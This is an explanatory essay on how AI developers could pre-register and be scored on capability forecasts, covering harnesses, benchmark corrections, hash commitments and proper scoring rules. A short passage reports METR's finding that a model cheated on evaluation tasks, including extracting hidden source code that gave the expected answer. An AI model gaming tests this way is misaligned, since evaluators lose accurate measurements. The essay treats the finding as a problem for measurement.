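The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and condensed histories, as it does in its own products. OpenAI wanted a test that matched how people use the model, whereas ARC Prize wanted the same simple conditions for every company. Both aims are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both results, but the results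 are easy to confuse. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol that came from the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

An entry should name one harness, one level of effort and one set of questions. A developer that considers the official harness unfair can register a second forecast for the harness it prefers, as long as it does so before the test.

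An entry also has to specify how to mark cheating. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated its 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
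|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

A forecast of 8 to 20 hours would have been right under METR's standard rule and wrong by a factor of more than 13 if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, partly because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. So the entry must specify a marking rule and what happens if the tester reports a number but doesn't trust it.

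### When the benchmark breaks

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share had risen to 42% by the time the corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

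Corrections on this scale can turn a good forecast into a bad one. Epoch removed seven of the hardest tier's 50 problems, and 12 of the remaining 43 were corrected. Suppose a model had 25 of the original 50 marked right, or 50%. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, and six of its other failures were right answers marked wrong, its score on the new version would be 31 out of 43, or 72%.

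Developers sometimes stop using a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and for a while most companies reported a score on it when they launched a model. OpenAI stopped in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned.

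Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't been trained on the answers would have been unlikely to score above about 84%. But all the models OpenAI checked, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions from memory. A developer that forecast 90% might have been proved right mainly because the answers had leaked into its training data.

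OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An entry that named SWE-bench Pro as its backup would again have had no reliable benchmark to be scored against.

OpenAI's reasons for dropping both tests were good. However, a developer heading for a miss would also benefit from finding fault with the benchmark, so it shouldn't be the one to decide that a forecast no longer counts. A workable rule would have four parts:

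- The judge uses the version of the benchmark named in the entry.
- If the benchmark's maintainers correct or remove more than a quarter of the questions, a backup test named in the entry decides instead.
- If the backup fails as well, or the tester can't give a reliable figure, the judge declares the forecast void and publishes the reason.
- The registry shows how many of each developer's forecasts ended this way.

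The quarter is an arbitrary cut-off, and fixing some number beforehand matters more than which number it is.

### Who measures, and by when

Someone other than the developer should take the measurement wherever possible, but that isn't always enough. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. The entry should also record who has seen the questions. It needs a compute limit too, because a model may do better with more time. The limit should be as precise as FrontierMath's, which cuts off each attempt at 1,000,000 tokens and forces the model to answer once it has used 660,000.

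The due date should be soon enough that the benchmark is still useful. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A sensible rule would make the result due 60 days after the model's release, with a final deadline in case the developer never releases it. After that deadline, the registry would mark the forecast overdue.

### How developers could game a registry

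A developer can follow every field in the form and still arrange to look good. These are the main ways to do it:

| Way to game the registry | Rule against it | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only what is nearly certain | The registry fixes the list of quantities and shows any that the developer leaves blank | Picking the easiest of the permitted benchmarks |
| Give very wide ranges | The developer states three percentiles, and the score rewards precision | Some padding |
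| Register late, after seeing partial results | The registry stamps the date and labels each entry with the stage of the run | Rehearsing privately |
| Pick the checkpoint or stopping point that fits the forecast | The entry names the version to test, such as the first one on general sale | Adjusting post-training to fit |
| Amend the forecast quietly | The registry keeps every version and the judge scores the first | Inventing a reason to declare the forecast void |
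| Leave a bad run unregistered | The registry lists every model released, with or without an entry | Hiding models that only the company's staff use |

Hullman's concern about private rehearsal applies less to pre-training, because few companies would pay for their largest run twice to improve a forecast. Post-training costs less to repeat, so the registry should give most weight to the forecast made before pre-training.

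Outsiders can easily spot an unregistered run once the model is on sale, but they may never learn about a model the company keeps for its own research. An auditor could check for such models by comparing the entries with the company's records of where large amounts of computing power went. The rule should count all the computing power that went into a model. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the limit by training several smaller models and merging them.

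### Sealing a forecast

Some forecasts would reveal too much to competitors if the developer published them straight away. A hash commitment lets it prove the date of a forecast while keeping the content secret. It works like this:

1. The developer writes the forecast as a text file, with every field filled in.
2. It adds a long string of random characters to the end.
3. It runs the whole file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. If even one character of the file changes, the code comes out completely different.
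4. It publishes the code somewhere that outsiders can date.
5. When the forecast falls due, it publishes the file, including the random characters. Anyone can run the file through the same function and check that the code matches.

The random characters stop people from guessing the forecast. Suppose the file contained only the sentence "The probability that this model will cross the cyberattack threshold is 35%". A competitor who guessed the wording could compute the code for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. With enough random characters at the end, there are far too many possible files to try.

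The hash function must also be strong. Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, an exercise for programmers, shows how someone could exploit a weak function by publishing a code, waiting for the baseball season to end, and then constructing a "prediction" that matches both the code and the results.

Anthropic already publishes hashes for security flaws, though not for forecasts. When it announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, more than 99% of the software vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic couldn't safely describe them, so it published hashes as commitments and promised the details once patches were in place. It now keeps a public ledger with one hash for each finding and adds detail to an entry as disclosure proceeds. This shows that a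 large developer can run such a system routinely.

The ledger's "date committed" would be unsuitable for forecasts because it comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than when Anthropic computed or listed the hash. For a forecast, the only date that should count is when outsiders could first see the hash.

Hashes also do not prevent selective reporting. A developer could seal several contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true, or never open an embarrassing one. The registry should therefore accept only one sealed entry per run for each quantity, publish the date on which the developer must open it, and give any unopened entry the worst possible score.

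No one can check the quality of a sealed forecast. When the developer opens the file, it may contain only "we expect significant progress", which is too vague to score. Somebody therefore has to read the entry when the developer deposits it.

### Public, auditor or government

With a public registry, anyone can check on the first day whether an entry is complete and precise. Only a public registry gives everyone an early warning, and a developer can't deny having made a forecast that thousands of people have read. The drawback is that competitors can read the forecasts too.

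Depositing a forecast with an auditor keeps it secret for a while but still lets someone check that it can be scored and that the developer has made only one. The registry's contract should let the auditor publish the forecast and the result on the due date without asking the developer again. METR's agreement with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol would not meet this standard, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it understood the review to be about confidential information and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

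Auditors may already hold similar figures. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who says he has no private information but strongly suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains the company's loss figures. If Calvin is right, depositing a loss forecast would be a small step for Anthropic.

Governments have powers that auditors lack. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes national registries in which developers would have to enter their most capable models before release. Developers that failed to comply would face fines based on their annual turnover, and businesses would have to check that any such model they used was registered. Unregistered models would therefore lose customers, which would push developers to register, much as medical journals pushed researchers to register trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones.

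But McKernon and colleagues designed their registry to describe finished models, and several of its features wouldn't suit forecasts. Developers would register a model before release, which is too late for a forecast of its capabilities. They would review and update their entries twice a year, which would ruin a forecast unless the registry also kept the original. They would need to maintain details only for the most capable models in each family, so they might stop maintaining the entry for a disappointing model, including its forecast. The registry would also be confidential, so the public couldn't hold a bad forecasting record against a developer.

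Entries would work best if they were partly public and partly sealed. A public index would list each entry's date, the run and quantities it covers, and the date its sealed parts will be opened. Benchmark ranges and threshold probabilities would be public from the start, because those forecasts give people warning. The developer could seal its loss forecast and computing power with an auditor and publish only a hash of them. Governments could read the sealed parts immediately, so they would still have notice.

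### A worked entry

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Turning this forecast into a registry entry would take a lot of work, because he gives no date for reaching that range, doesn't define "transformative", and says OpenAI may not be testing for the new capabilities today. He also proposes an industry limit on development based partly on loss but, as PYMNTS noted, doesn't set a first limit or a date for one.

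His sentence contains two forecasts: that OpenAI will train a model with a loss of 0.70 or lower, and that such a model will be able to do important new things. An entry should list them separately, or nobody could tell which had failed. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | The first OpenAI pre-training run to finish with a loss of 0.70 or lower |
| Computing power | A range, sealed with the auditor |
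| Forecast A | 75% chance that such a run finishes by 31 December 2027 |
| Forecast B | If A comes true, 80% chance that the finished model has at least one new transformative capability |
| Forecast C | If A comes true, the chance of such a capability in each field: AI research 45%, cyberattack 40%, biology 25%, any field not named here 30% |
| Test text for A | The fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that it uses now, with a published hash |
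| Comparison model for B and C | The OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 |
| Harness and budget | The same tools and spending limit for both models |
| Who measures | The auditor measures the loss; five outside specialists in the relevant field judge each capability |
| Date due | A on 31 December 2027; B and C six months after outside testers get the finished model |
| If plans change | A lapses if OpenAI publicly accepts a limit above 0.70 before reaching it; B and C lapse if A fails or lapses |

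The hash of the test text stops OpenAI from swapping in an easier test later. The auditor would also have to check that OpenAI had kept the text out of the training data.

Forecast B can leave the capability unnamed as long as the entry fixes the test it must pass. During the six months, anyone could nominate a type of task, with at least 20 examples. The task type would count as new if the comparison model completed no more than 5% of the examples and the new model completed at least half. It would count as transformative if four of the five specialists agreed that it mattered as much to their field as the solutions to open problems did to mathematics, which is Pachocki's example. The specialists might disagree, but the entry at least specifies whose opinion decides. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the capabilities will be, and the "any field not named here" line in forecast C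 expresses that uncertainty as a probability.

The clause about a limit protects OpenAI's forecasting record if it accepts the kind of limit that Pachocki proposes and stops at, say, 0.72.

Forecast B coming true wouldn't prove that the lower loss had produced the new capability. GPT-5.2 would almost certainly have passed the same test against GPT-4, although their losses were nearly equal. OpenAI could check this by applying the new post-training to the older base model and rerunning the tests. If the older model gained the same ability, post-training would be the cause.

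## How should a developer's record be scored over time?

A probabilistic forecast is hard to call right or wrong. If OpenAI had registered the invented forecast of a 75% chance of reaching a loss of 0.70 by the end of 2027 and then missed the date, it could fairly reply that it had allowed a 25% chance of missing. The judge needs a rule for scoring each forecast against its outcome, and a way to combine a few dozen scores into a record that outsiders can read.

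### Scoring a probability

A well-known rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. (A language model's loss is an average of such scores.) Lower is better with both rules. Applied to a forecast that a model will cross a dangerous-capability threshold, they give:

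| Stated chance of crossing | Brier, if it crosses | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it crosses | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating what it really believes. Researchers developed such rules in the 1970s for weather forecasting, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The standard treatment is by Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*. (They write their scores so that higher is better, and their Brier score counts the event and its opposite separately, so 0.81 here is −1.62 there.)

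Suppose a developer privately believes there is a 30% chance that its model will cross the threshold. If it says 30%, its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it says 10% to sound reassuring, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse. If the judge instead used the gap between p and o without squaring it, an honest 30% would score 0.42 on average and a false 0% would score 0.30. Developers would then get their best expected score by reporting 0% for any risk below 50%.

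An improper rule can reward forecasters for becoming much more overconfident. Gneiting and Raftery showed this by calculating which adjustment to the spread of 16,015 air pressure forecasts would earn the best score under each of six rules. The forecasts, for the Pacific Northwest, were already overconfident, with typical errors about 1.55 times as large as the stated spread. Under the four proper rules, the best adjustment was to widen the spread by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.4. Under the two improper rules, it was to shrink the spread to 5% and 2% of its original size.

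The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on small probabilities. If a model crosses a threshold, a developer that had said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and one that had said 0.1% gets 0.998, which is nearly the same. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The difference matters to people who act on the forecast, and their cut-offs vary. The cyber agency in the earlier example had a cut-off of 10%. The Brier score gives equal weight to every cut-off from 0% to 100%, while the logarithmic score gives a cut-off of 1% about 25 times the weight of a cut-off of 50%.

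That is an argument for using the logarithmic score for dangerous capabilities. But a single forecast of 0% for something that happens gets an infinite penalty, which makes the developer's average infinite from then on. A registry could publish both scores and reject probabilities below 0.1%.

### Scoring a range

For a benchmark score, a developer registers a range. The interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing it:

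interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

Here l and u are the bottom and top of the range, and α is the probability the developer gave to outcomes outside it. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the range adds a penalty of 10.

| Registered 80% range | Outcome 60 | Outcome 78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 20 | 20 + 10 × 8 = 100 |
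| 40 to 85 | 45 | 45 |

The narrow range scores better if the developer really knows that much, and much worse if it doesn't. The factor of 10 makes the rule proper. Raising the top of the range by one point always adds one point to the developer's score, and takes ten points off whenever the outcome is higher still. This helps only if the developer thinks the chance of a higher outcome is above 10%, so it gains nothing on average by padding its range to make a hit more likely.

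Counting how often outcomes fall inside the ranges is simpler, but it can mislead even with unlimited data. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods for producing 95% ranges. Each method's ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time, but their average interval scores were 9.55, 10.64 and 16.09 (lower is better). The method with the narrowest ranges came second because it shrank its range to a single point when the outcome was hardest to predict.

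If the developer registers a full probability curve, the judge can use the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

F(y) is the stated chance that the result will be y or lower, x is the actual result, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. For every possible cut-off y, the judge treats "the result will be y or lower" as a yes-or-no forecast and calculates its Brier score, then adds up the scores.

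For example, a developer might forecast that its model will score either 60% or 70%, with equal probability. If the model scores 70%, then for every cut-off between 60 and 70, the developer gave a 50% chance that the score would fall below it, and it didn't. Each of these forecasts has a Brier score of 0.25, and over ten points they add up to 2.5. A developer that forecast only 60% would score 10, which is the size of its error. This makes the rule useful for comparing single-number forecasts like Marin's with forecasts that have a spread.

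If a developer registers only three percentiles, the judge can score them without inventing the rest of the curve. The judge adds the interval score for the outer two percentiles to the absolute distance between the middle one and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a total of this kind is still proper.

### Near the ceiling

How much a three-point forecast error matters depends on the model's benchmark score. A model that improves from 50% to 53% eliminates 6% of its mistakes, while one that improves from 95% to 98% eliminates 60%. If the judge measures error in percentage points, a developer that forecasts 95% for a model that reaches 98% gets the same score as one that forecasts 50% for a model that reaches 53%.

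Log-odds correct for this. The log-odds of a score s, written as a fraction, are ln(s / (1 − s)). A rise from 50% to 53% takes the log-odds from 0 to 0.12, while a rise from 95% to 98% takes them from 2.94 to 3.89, a step about eight times as large. The judge can convert the registered percentiles and the outcome to log-odds and then apply the interval score. The method works badly in the last per cent or two, where a few faulty questions can affect the result more than the model's ability does, and at exactly 100% the log-odds are infinite, but a benchmark that close to its ceiling shouldn't be in the registry anyway.

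Time horizons need a similar conversion. A forecast of one hour for a model that reaches two hours is as far off as a forecast of ten hours for a model that reaches twenty, so the judge should measure errors in doublings.

### Too high or too low

All of these scores give the same result for overestimates and underestimates of the same size, though the consequences are very different. A developer gets 0.81 if it forecasts a 10% chance of crossing a threshold that its model then crosses, or a 90% chance of crossing one that its model stays below. In the first case, the company may have trained a dangerous model behind safeguards that were too weak for it. In the second, it has spent money on protection that it didn't yet need.

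A registry could weight errors more heavily when a model crosses a threshold, for instance by doubling the Brier penalty, but this would make the score improper. A developer that believed the chance of a crossing was 30% would get its best expected score by forecasting 46%. Gneiting and Raftery note that asymmetric proper rules exist, but these rules are harder to explain to the journalists and officials whose opinion is supposed to be the sanction.

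It is easier to penalize errors equally in both directions and report their direction alongside the score. For ranges, the registry can report how many models did better than the developer's middle forecast. When a model beats its forecast, that still counts as an error, as with Marin's run, which ended below its registered loss. For thresholds, the registry can add up the stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of crossings. If ten forecasts add up to 1.5 expected crossings and four happen, the developer has been underestimating danger.

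### Choosing something to compare with

An average Brier score of 0.15 means little on its own. It would be poor for a developer whose models were obviously not going to cross any capability threshold, and very good for one whose models were all borderline. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters have answered exactly the same questions, since some outcomes are harder to predict than others.

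Weather forecasters deal with this by using a skill score, which compares the forecaster with a simple reference method on the same questions. When lower scores are better and a perfect score is zero, the formula is:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / reference's average score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one that does no better than the reference has a skill of 0. If the developer's average score is 0.15 and the reference's is 0.20, the developer's skill is 0.25. In meteorology, the reference is usually the historical record for the place and date. AI has no equally stable record, but a registry could use the developer's previous model, an extrapolated trend or independent forecasters as the reference.

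The previous model is the easiest of these to beat, because a developer that expects some improvement will usually come closer than a forecast of no change. The result also depends on which previous model the judge uses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey from the end of 2024 in which 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field, predicted the best scores of 2025. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the actual result was 80.9%, an error of about 7 points. The best score when the survey opened was 55%, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 26 points, and the forecasters' skill was 0.73. A few weeks later, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 71.7%. Measured against that score, the same forecast has a skill of only 0.23.

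Comparison with a trend extrapolation is a tougher test, and roughly the right one, because it measures whether the developer knows more than anyone could learn by extending the trend in published results. The registry has to fix the extrapolation formula in advance, including how many past models to use, because a judge who chose it afterwards could make almost any developer look skilful or foolish.

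Independent forecasters can use news that a trend line leaves out, but they lack the developer's private results from small models. A developer should therefore forecast more accurately than they do. If it repeatedly fails to, either its inside information has little predictive value or it isn't using that information in its forecasts.

The forecasters can also do badly themselves. The survey asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating in four areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The fourth area was persuasion, for which the median answer was 40%, but OpenAI removed it from its framework before the end of the year.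 If OpenAI had kept the area and left its rating unchanged, the average score would have improved to 0.23, which is better than answering 50% every time.

METR provides another kind of outside forecast, since it both extrapolates the trend and measures the result. In 2025 it measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, near the upper edge of its earlier forecasts. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that capabilities may recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. One result near the upper edge of a range is mild evidence that the forecast was too low. Even when a forecaster is well calibrated, one outcome in ten will fall in the top tenth of the forecast distribution by luck. The chance of three independent outcomes in a row falling there is one in a thousand, so luck would be a poor explanation for such a run.

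The measurement is uncertain too. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That range covers more than two doublings, which is about nine months of progress even if the horizon doubles every four months. A developer whose forecast was half a year too cautious might not look wrong. The registry should publish the error bar on the outcome along with the score, and shouldn't rank developers on differences smaller than the error bar.

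Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, which means a forecaster can improve its expected score by misreporting its beliefs. The benefit becomes negligible over a large number of independent forecasts, but AI developers will have very few, so this flaw matters more for them than for weather forecasters. Suppose a developer makes just one forecast and believes its model has a 30% chance of crossing the threshold, while the reference forecast gives 10%. If the model doesn't cross, the reference scores 0.01, and dividing by such a small number gives the developer's honest 30% a very poor skill score. The developer therefore maximizes its expected skill score by forecasting about 0.5%.

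The registry can avoid this problem by subtracting the developer's average score from the reference's, which here gives 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. The developer can't affect the reference's score, so it still does best by forecasting honestly. The registry can start reporting ratios once the record is long.

### How much a short record can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. Over a long record, 80% ranges should contain about 80% of outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have six or fewer of ten outcomes fall inside its ranges 12% of the time, so a developer with six of ten inside has shown only weak evidence of overconfidence. For 24 or fewer of 40, the same proportion, the chance drops to 0.3%.

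Bad forecasters can also get lucky. If a developer's 80% ranges have only a 60% chance of containing the outcome, it still has a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Over 40 forecasts, its chance of getting at least 32 right is 0.6%.

| Result | Chance for a calibrated forecaster (80%) | Chance for an overconfident one (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer of 10 | 12% | 62% |
| 24 or fewer of 40 | 0.3% | 56% |
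| 8 or more of 10 | 68% | 17% |
| 32 or more of 40 | 59% | 0.6% |

Those percentages assume that the forecasts are independent, in which case forty results would be enough to detect serious overconfidence. A developer that releases two large models a year and registers five ranges for each would have forty results in four years. But five forecasts about one model are not independent. If the model's post-training goes unexpectedly well, it will probably beat its forecasts in coding, mathematics and computer use together. Epoch AI found that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey were quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying factor.

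In the worst case, all five forecasts for a model succeed or fail together, and a record of 25 out of 40 is only as informative as 5 out of 8. A calibrated developer would do that badly 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% if all 40 forecasts were independent. The true probability is somewhere between these figures, so the registry should show the number of models next to the number of forecasts, and average the scores within each model before averaging across models.

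Developers' errors can also be correlated. If a new training method spreads through the industry in one year, every developer may underestimate its next model. Comparing developers on the same questions removes much of this shared error from their scores, but it hides when the whole industry was wrong. A government would most want to know that, so the registry should also publish the industry's average error.

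There may not be time to gather more data if dangerous models are only a few generations away. *Declare and Justify* warns that new algorithms could disrupt forecasts, so a good record with one generation of methods may not carry over to the next. A developer could build a record faster by registering forecasts for its small and medium-sized models, since it trains many more of those. Accurate forecasts for these models would show that the team is calibrated in general, but they would be weaker evidence about the largest model, where a failure would matter most.

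A short record can reveal large errors more easily than it can show that a developer forecasts well. If a developer gives its model a 1% chance of crossing each of two thresholds and the model crosses both, there is a serious problem with the developer's forecasts or assumptions, even though two results are far too few for a calibration curve.

### The budget office's reviews

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts federal spending and revenue for Congress, has reviewed its own accuracy for long enough to show what a mature record looks like. In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*, CBO (2026) compares its forecasts with what happened and with its usual errors since the 1980s:

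| Forecast of June 2024 for fiscal 2025 | Error | Average size of past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6% too low | 6% |
| Spending | 2% too low | 3% |
| Deficit | Too high by 0.7% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reports the size and direction of its forecast errors separately. It overestimated the deficit in about two-thirds of the 40 years from 1985 to 2024. An unbiased forecaster would overestimate at least that often only about 2% of the time, if the years were independent. Seven overestimates in a ten-year record would have been unremarkable, since the chance of at least that many is 17%. The errors average only 0.2% of GDP when overestimates and underestimates offset each other, so the rarer underestimates must have been larger on average, which a count of directions alone would not show.

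CBO measures errors in its deficit forecasts as a share of GDP, not of the deficit itself, because when the deficit is tiny, even a small error would be a huge percentage of it. The choice of scale poses a similar problem near a benchmark's ceiling.

CBO's treatment of changes of plan is the most useful part for AI developers. CBO doesn't try to predict new laws, so before scoring a forecast it adds the estimated effect of laws passed since. It made those estimates with Congress's tax staff, and any mistakes in them still count as errors. Changes in administrative policy are harder to separate out, and by convention CBO counts their effects as errors too. In 2025 the government raised tariffs, and customs duties brought in $195 billion instead of the forecast $76 billion. CBO reported that its June forecast of the deficit was off by $214 billion with customs duties included and by $95 billion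 without them.

When a developer doubles the length of a training run or switches to a new post-training method, a registry could publish a second figure next to the official score, showing how much of the forecast error came from the change. Readers could then decide whether the change excuses the error.

CBO also scores its January 2025 forecast, made a few months into the fiscal year. Its revenue error was 4%, compared with 6% for the earlier June forecast. Because later forecasts can draw on more information, a registry should score forecasts made before pre-training separately from those made after it. If the registry averaged them, a developer could improve its record by filing many late forecasts.

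Totals and averages can hide errors that cancel out. CBO forecast $184 billion for a group of smaller revenue sources that brought in $183 billion, but within that group its forecasts were 9% too low for excise taxes and 17% too high for estate and gift taxes. Similarly, a developer whose forecasts were 15 points too high on mathematics and 15 points too low on cyberattack would have an average signed error of zero.

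CBO (2025), in its *Economic Forecasting Record*, compares its economic forecasts, some dating back to 1976, with those of the president's administration and two surveys of private forecasters. In its slides on the economic outlook, CBO (2026) also gives a range for unemployment in 2026, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the rate will be between 3.9% and 5.4%. About a third of such ranges should miss, so a forecaster whose two-thirds ranges never missed would be making them too wide.

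CBO has no product to sell, though, and it forecasts the same few quantities every year. AI developers will have to change benchmarks as models outgrow them, so they will never have 40 years of comparable errors. They can still copy CBO's routine of publishing its record on schedule and in the same layout every time, whether or not the forecast was good, with the data for anyone to check.

### Grading AI 2027

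The closest thing to such a review in AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to and beyond human level. Early the next year, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events by measuring the pace of progress. If the scenario predicted that AI would reach a certain benchmark score in six months and it took nine, progress would be running at about 67% of the predicted pace.

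The overall grade was about 65%. The group later raised it to 75%, and in an August 2026 update, AI Futures Project put progress at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. A grade that changes this much in a few months reflects both recent events and how the graders count.

The first review shows how much a score can depend on the averaging method. The group averaged its predictions within categories and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group used categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated the result. That is a good reason, and the choice lowered the group's own score. Still, the post doesn't mention any weighting fixed in April 2025, and a company with investors might have found an equally good reason to report the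 84% median.

One prediction has two grades because the group's published graph of how coding time horizons would grow contained an error. The review reports that progress ran at 66% of the pace on the published graph but at 104% of the pace in the model the graph was meant to show. A registry should score the published graph, since that is what people saw and may have relied on.

Another grade was low because the group revised its starting point. The scenario included estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research, and it was written before METR released a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The group later decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. AI Futures Project told a reader that the estimate for late 2025 was about the same as the original starting estimate. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one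 of the scenario's authors attributed most of the low grade to this revision and much less of it to slower growth. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the forecast and its outcome were both the group's own estimates.

The written predictions were easier to grade leniently, and the group judged most of them to be on pace. The group had predicted that developers would frequently update their models, and a reader objected that it had never defined "frequently". A registry would have sent that prediction back and asked for a rule for deciding whether it had come true.

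Pace is intuitive and shows at a glance whether progress is ahead of or behind the scenario. But a pace of 65% doesn't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because a scenario is a single path with no probabilities attached. Forecasters who privately gave progress this slow a 40% chance would not be surprised by the result, but those who gave it 2% should rethink their methods. A registry could show pace in addition to a proper score, but not as a replacement for one.

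Despite these weaknesses, the group published a grade below 100%, the alternative calculations and its own mistakes. It could do this because it had written down numbers.

### A scorecard that counts blanks

A developer that registers no forecasts can't be wrong, so a table of scores alone would favour developers that stay silent. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true, but says the company deserves some credit for making it. It also says that additional, more precise forecasts for the period before then would have been welcome. A scorecard can give developers credit for making forecasts by listing every forecast that was due.

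This example record is for an invented developer with three models. Each model should have one forecast of loss, four of benchmark scores and three of dangerous-capability thresholds.

| | Loss | Benchmark scores | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts due | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Missing | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Result overdue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Void | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scored | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Inside the 80% range | 3 of 3 | 5 of 8 | Not applicable |
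| Average score (lower is better) | 0.012 bits per byte | 31 points | 0.20 |
| Reference on the same questions | 0.040 (previous model) | 38 (trend) | 0.14 (independent forecasters) |
| Average with missing and overdue entries included | 0.012 bits per byte | 50 points | 0.47 |
| Direction | 2 of 3 models better than forecast | 6 of 8 scores higher than forecast | 1.25 crossings expected, 2 happened |

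The loss and benchmark columns use the interval score, and the thresholds column uses the Brier score. The six threshold forecasts were 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The models crossed two of the thresholds, one forecast at 10% and the one forecast at 50%.

For the second average, the registry gives each missing threshold forecast a score of 1, the worst possible. If it instead treated a missing forecast as 50% and gave it 0.25, a developer with honest forecasts near 50% would lose almost nothing by leaving them out. A missing or overdue benchmark entry gets 100, the score for a range from 0% to 100%. An honest forecast can't be expected to do worse than that, so a developer can always expect a better score by filing one. Void entries don't count in either average, though the registry still lists them.

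This developer beat the trend on benchmarks but did worse than outsiders on the thresholds, and its errors tend to be underestimates of its models' capabilities. These findings are still tentative, because a calibrated forecaster would get five or fewer of eight results inside its ranges 20% of the time, even if the eight results were independent, and the six threshold results come from only two models. The developer left all three threshold forecasts blank for its latest model, and readers can ask it why without waiting for more results.

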